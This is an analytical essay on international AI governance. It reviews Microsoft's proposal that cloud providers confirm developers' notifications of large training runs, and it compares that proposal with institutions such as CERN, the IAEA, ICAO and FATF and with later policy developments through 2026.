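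CERN lets countries share equipment that none of them could easily afford alone. Its 23 member states pay according to national income, more than 13,000 physicists use its machines, and its founding convention requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work. An AI version might give university researchers the computing power that only large companies now have. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, who once ran CERN, noted that such a body could buy computing capacity fairly quickly, whereas a particle accelerator takes decades to build. Relying on a single supplier would make the technology easier to combine, he wrote, but would raise the question of which members' industries benefit. Microsoft would be an obvious bidder to supply that capacity. CERN's openness would be harder to copy, because publishing everything about a dangerous model could help people misuse it.

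### One agency or many

Morse also wrote the book's comparative chapter. She draws on the political scientist Robert Keohane, who argued that states create international organisations to share information, to make breaking rules more costly and to make cooperation cheaper. Her five lessons for AI are practical:

1. Governments should first decide which problem is most urgent. If they disagree about the risks, they need something like the IPCC. If they agree on the risks but expect some states to ignore the rules, FATF or ICAO is a better guide.
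2. Powerful states have to lead. The IAEA, ICAO and FATF all owed much of their success to American support.
3. The first agreement need not be the last. Countries have concluded 13 conventions and protocols against particular kinds of terrorism without ever agreeing on what terrorism is.
4. Legal authority and real influence are different things. FATF has no legal status and changes what banks do, while the Security Council can authorise force and rarely does.
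5. Any new body will have to fit in among more than 400 existing ones, some of which will want a say.

The American vote against the UN panel suggests that the second lesson is the most worrying for anyone hoping for quick progress. The third and fourth lessons support Microsoft's preference for starting with informal arrangements.

Klein and Patrick reached nearly the same position two months before the book came out. They expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge, and their four functions closely match Microsoft's. Such a system can start without a treaty, and governments can choose different partners for different problems. The Carnegie Endowment paper differs mainly in emphasis. It focuses more on rivalry between states and their military use of AI, and it is blunter about the drawbacks. Overlapping bodies can leave gaps or duplicate work,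 and a country that dislikes one forum can go to another or set up its own. Klein and Patrick cite cyberspace as a warning of how bad these problems can get when the major powers disagree.

A patchwork of bodies also suits a company like Microsoft, which can afford to send experts to every forum, unlike a small country or a charity. This is a reason to ask who would be present when these bodies write their standards, though it doesn't prove that the patchwork is wrong.

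Whether one strong agency is necessary depends mostly on how much harm a single violation could do. Aviation and finance can tolerate some failures, because regulators can punish an airline that cuts corners or a bank that launders money after the fact. OpenAI's founders had in mind a technology whose failure might be catastrophic even once, and lists, audits and peer pressure would then come too late. Among the institutions in the book, only the IAEA has a mandate that fits such a danger, and it did not stop North Korea from getting nuclear weapons. The book's network therefore looks too weak for superintelligence. An agency that might be strong enough would need an agreement among rival powers, which nobody has yet secured. The case for combining functions is much better for more ordinary risks, such as badly tested products crossing borders.

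### From institutions to testing

In discussions before the book's September 2024 revision, some participants told Smith and Crampton to look at medicines and cybersecurity as well. This advice, along with the revision's greater emphasis on science and the UN, shaped what Microsoft did next. In December 2024, its Office of Responsible AI gathered experts from eight fields, including medicines and cybersecurity, to study how each field tests for risk. Microsoft published their case studies in *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* in June 2025. A white paper of the same title followed in August and included recommendations for policymakers.

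The experts found that every testing system trades some goals against others. Aviation, nuclear energy, medical devices and pharmaceuticals require strict tests before use. These tests give strong assurance but are expensive and slow to change. They rest on decades of rules, which often followed well-documented disasters. Cybersecurity specialists and bank supervisors face constantly changing conditions, so they often use tests to learn about risks rather than to trigger enforcement. The experts also agreed that early design choices are hard to undo, which is in tension with Morse's advice to start small and improve later.

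Microsoft conceded that no analogy fits AI perfectly. It found genome editing and nanoscience especially useful for thinking about general-purpose technologies, because the risks of both vary so much with the application. Experts in those fields said it is difficult to set risk thresholds before anyone knows what a technology will be used for. That is a problem for the licence Microsoft had requested in 2023, because a regulator would have to judge a highly capable model before its release, whereas a drug regulator can consider which disease a new medicine treats.

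## Whether cloud companies should help governments check AI developers

In their 2024 book, Smith and Crampton propose a plan for the gravest risks that begins with an easier step than requiring approval before release. Developers would tell their own government before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the compute would confirm what they had said. Approval before release would come last. Microsoft had already supported a coordinated global licensing regime in its October 2023 response to the British AI safety summit, according to a summary in *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

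### The scheme in order

The parts would arrive roughly in this sequence:

1. National AI safety institutes agree on how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and on the thresholds above which extra rules apply.
2. A developer planning a model above the threshold notifies its home government and explains how it will assess and reduce the risks.
3. The compute provider identifies the customer, asks for proof of that notification, and tells its own home government that the customer is using a very large amount of compute.
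4. Governments that have joined the agreement exchange the reports and match them.
5. Later, when the tests are good enough, the developer also needs safety approval from its home government or from an assessor the institutes have accredited. Other members accept that approval. Compute providers need a licence, which they keep only if they check customers and meet shared security standards.

No one needs permission to train a model until the last stage. Before then, governments only find out what is happening, which Smith and Crampton compare to knowing which aircraft are on their national registers. The last stage brings back the licences Microsoft proposed in 2023 and makes them valid across borders. States would agree on standards together and enforce them at home, as they do with ICAO and FATF.

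### A run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

Suppose a company in country A plans a model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text. By the rule of thumb for training compute, it needs

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

It rents the chips from a cloud company in country B. Heim, Fist and colleagues estimated in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. On the same assumptions, this smaller run would occupy about 18,000 chips for 90 days.

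If both countries use a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, as the EU does, four messages follow:

| From | To | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Government of A | The planned run, its risks and the safeguards |
| Developer | Compute provider in B | Proof that it has notified A |
| Compute provider | Government of B | The customer's very large use of compute |
| Government of B | Government of A | The provider's report, to compare with the developer's |

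If the developer had told A nothing, B's report would arrive with no match, and A would know whom to question.

If A and B both used the 10²⁶ threshold from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, neither company would have to report the run, which is less than a third of that size. The worst case is that A uses the European figure and B the American one. The developer would then have to notify A, but the provider would have no duty to tell B, so A would have only the developer's report to rely on. Smith and Crampton cited the tenfold gap between the two thresholds as a reason for the institutes to coordinate.

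The gap has become harder to close since President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which left no federal threshold to align with Europe's. That September, California used the 10²⁶ figure in its law on frontier models to decide who must publish safety plans and report incidents, not who must give notice before training. The EU's threshold has had legal consequences since August 2025.

### What a compute provider can see

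The best argument for involving cloud companies is that a large training run is very hard to hide from whoever supplies the chips. Heim and colleagues found that providers already record most of what a regulator would need. To bill customers, they track how many chips each one rents and for how long. Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the hours rented gives the most compute the customer could have used. Few customers rent tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network, so a provider would need to look closely at only a handful.

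It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. Training tends to keep them busy at a steady rate, with little traffic to the outside internet, whereas a model serving the public constantly exchanges data with its users. In one set of experiments, software using such patterns distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a small range of equipment, and nobody was trying to fool them. Heim and colleagues thought even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each false alarm went to a regulator.

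A provider also cannot tell which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without reading the customer's code and data. Some newer chips have a sealed area that may eventually let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else. Until that works at scale, a cloud company can check the size of a run fairly well but can learn very little about its safety. This makes it much better suited to the notification stage than to the approval stage, where it could do little more than ask the developer for a certificate.

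The other argument in favour is about protecting secrets. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies. Each country's own regulator would oversee the companies inside its borders, so foreign inspectors would have no reason to enter a laboratory. Rival states would be tempted to use such inspections for spying, which Trager and colleagues believe happened at the IAEA. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. Smith and Crampton would also have developers answer to their home governments.

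The two papers are not independent support for Microsoft's plan. Two of the certification paper's twelve authors, Owen Larter and Simon Staffell, worked at Microsoft, and Larter also commented on the cloud paper. Lennart Heim helped write both. The papers' technical findings can still be right, but their policy ideas unsurprisingly resemble the book's.

### Who would escape

Smith and Crampton concede two of the main objections, that better algorithms weaken compute thresholds and that the checks raise problems of privacy and sovereignty. They only briefly discuss countries that stay outside the agreement. They don't discuss developers who own their datacentres, training runs split among several providers, or cloud companies that compete with the customers they check.

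Smith and Crampton suggested that developers based outside the agreement could choose to notify a participating country. A careful company might do that, but one with something to hide would not. If that company rented chips from a provider inside the agreement, the provider would still see the training run, but nobody in the agreement would see it if the company rented chips at home. Heim and colleagues add that strict rules in a few countries could drive customers and datacentres elsewhere.

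Trager and colleagues proposed tougher measures. Members could refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The proposal included an option to certify only countries that had written such bans into their own law. A member that failed to enforce the bans against an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate. Smith and Crampton cited the paper when discussing how risks cross borders but left the trade bans out of their scheme. That makes their agreement easier to join but gives reluctant states less reason to join it. Cutting off chips, however, works only while the United States and its allies lead in making them.

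Developers who own their datacentres are a bigger problem, because they include some of the companies it is most important to cover. When Google trains a model on its own chips, the customer and the provider are the same company, so comparing their reports proves very little. Heim and colleagues would treat such internal use as a sale, so that a company could not avoid the rules by claiming to have no customer. They also suggested whistleblower protections and government inspections. Inspections would probably be necessary, which removes much of the appeal of relying on cloud companies.

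Better algorithms would leave fewer models covered even if every company were honest. If new methods cut the compute needed for the model in the example to a quarter, its training would take 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and fall below the European threshold, although the model would be just as capable. Smith and Crampton proposed moving towards direct tests of ability, as Microsoft had in 2023. But the notification is due before training, when there is no model to test.

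A dishonest developer could get the same result by splitting the original run among four providers, training the model with each in turn for 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The developer would still be breaking the law, but no single provider would have a run to report. Heim and colleagues considered this trick impractical for the next generation of models, which they expected to need about ten times as much compute. A developer would then need more than ten large providers to stay below the threshold with each. Their argument is good for a run far above the threshold but poor for one only three times above it. Providers could catch such cases by pooling their records, but sharing customer information with competitors may itself break competition law.

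### Privacy and conflicts of interest

Smith and Crampton address privacy in an endnote to the book, where they concede that notification and customer checks "require careful calibration". Personal privacy is probably the smaller part of the problem, because the customers are a few large companies and European data protection law mainly protects individuals.

Sovereignty is a harder problem. Under the book's scheme, an American cloud company would tell Washington about a French developer's next large model, perhaps months before its release. France might learn of it at the same time but still object to the information going through Washington. Heim and colleagues note that the EU's highest court twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States. They suggest that providers could report to the government of the customer's country if it is an ally. In the worked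 example, the provider in B would then report directly to A. This seems a better design between friendly countries, though B would know less about what its own datacentres were being used for.

Cloud companies could have two kinds of commercial conflict of interest. A cloud company that also builds models would learn when a rival plans to train and roughly how large its model will be. To address this, Microsoft promises in the Korean paper not to use such information to compete. If the customer is a partner, the provider may instead be too lenient. Heim and colleagues name Microsoft and OpenAI as an example of such close ties, which they warn can create "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". Microsoft earns money from OpenAI's use of its datacentres and owns part of the company, so a delay to OpenAI's next model could reduce both Microsoft's datacentre revenue and the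 value of its stake.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for outside evaluators of AI models to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The letter is about testers, not cloud companies, but a compute provider would fail this standard of independence because the developer is its customer. Governments could still use its reports, as tax offices use what employers report about wages. They would need the power to audit those reports, and it would help if providers needed a licence that they could lose for lying.

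### Common reporting and wider access

The book's plans for ordinary commerce would require much less of governments. Smith and Crampton wanted the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to collect reports from companies on how they follow the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. National regulators could copy the common questions and document templates while they were still writing their own rules, because Smith and Crampton thought aligning the rules afterwards would be much harder. Eventually, one country might accept another's assessment of a product, as the EU already does for some medical devices and machinery.

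The OECD opened its reporting system in February 2025 and published the first reports that April, including one from Microsoft. Reporting is voluntary, and the companies describe their own practices. A customer, or a regulator drafting a form, can use the reports to compare what two developers say about testing or security. But the reports can't replace the notification scheme, because a company that wanted to conceal a training run could leave it out of its report.

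The book calls on governments, development banks and companies to widen access by paying for computing power, internet connections and training. One of its better examples is a Latin American development bank's project to build a network of computing centres, starting in Chile and the Dominican Republic. Smith and Crampton also list more than $17.5 billion of Microsoft spending on datacentres, but in Australia, the UK, Europe and Japan, which already have plenty of investment. They say the company's AI skills programme reached more than 80 million people in about a year, but that figure doesn't measure how much anyone learned.

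The proposal to give technical help to countries setting up new safety institutes would serve both access and safety. Without that help, a small country could be notified about a highly capable model and have nobody able to assess it.

### What exists in late 2026

The first stage of the scheme has progressed the most. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. Their mission statement described them as "technical organisations". In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The British government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

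The members, which do not include China, met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice. Britain's AI Security Institute describes the guide in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, drawing out a model's full abilities and making results comparable. This is close to the scientific work that Smith and Crampton wanted from the institutes, but far from a common threshold or a system for accrediting assessors.

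The United States has moved away from routine reporting by cloud companies. The Commerce Department's unfinished rule on foreign customers left American developers to report on themselves, and its section on large training runs was based on the executive order that Trump later revoked. In May 2025 the department took a narrower approach under export-control law. It warned cloud companies that they may need a licence if they know a customer from China or certain other countries will train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A company that asks its customers few questions may never learn that they plan to do this.

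Talks between the United States and China have begun to cover some of the same dangers. In September 2026, Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* reported that Washington had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of an agreement on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. An incident channel could one day carry notices of training runs, but it is a much smaller commitment than giving those notices, because a government can wait until something has gone wrong before using it.

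### Microsoft's later position

Microsoft's more recent work concentrates on what happens inside AI companies. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how Microsoft tests its most advanced models. For each dangerous ability, the company identifies who might misuse a model and what currently hinders them, then focuses its tests on the most likely and most harmful cases. A developer could give its government an assessment like this under the notification scheme, but Microsoft wrote the framework to govern its own models.

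In September 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, joined the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, according to the AI Evaluator Forum. These evaluators could examine models trained in a company's own datacentre, which the book's matching of reports would largely miss. They could also see how a developer trains and guards a model, while a cloud company mostly sees how many chips the developer uses. Nadella's call would work well with the 2024 scheme, but it leaves open whether Microsoft still wants governments to make cloud companies, including itself, report on their customers.
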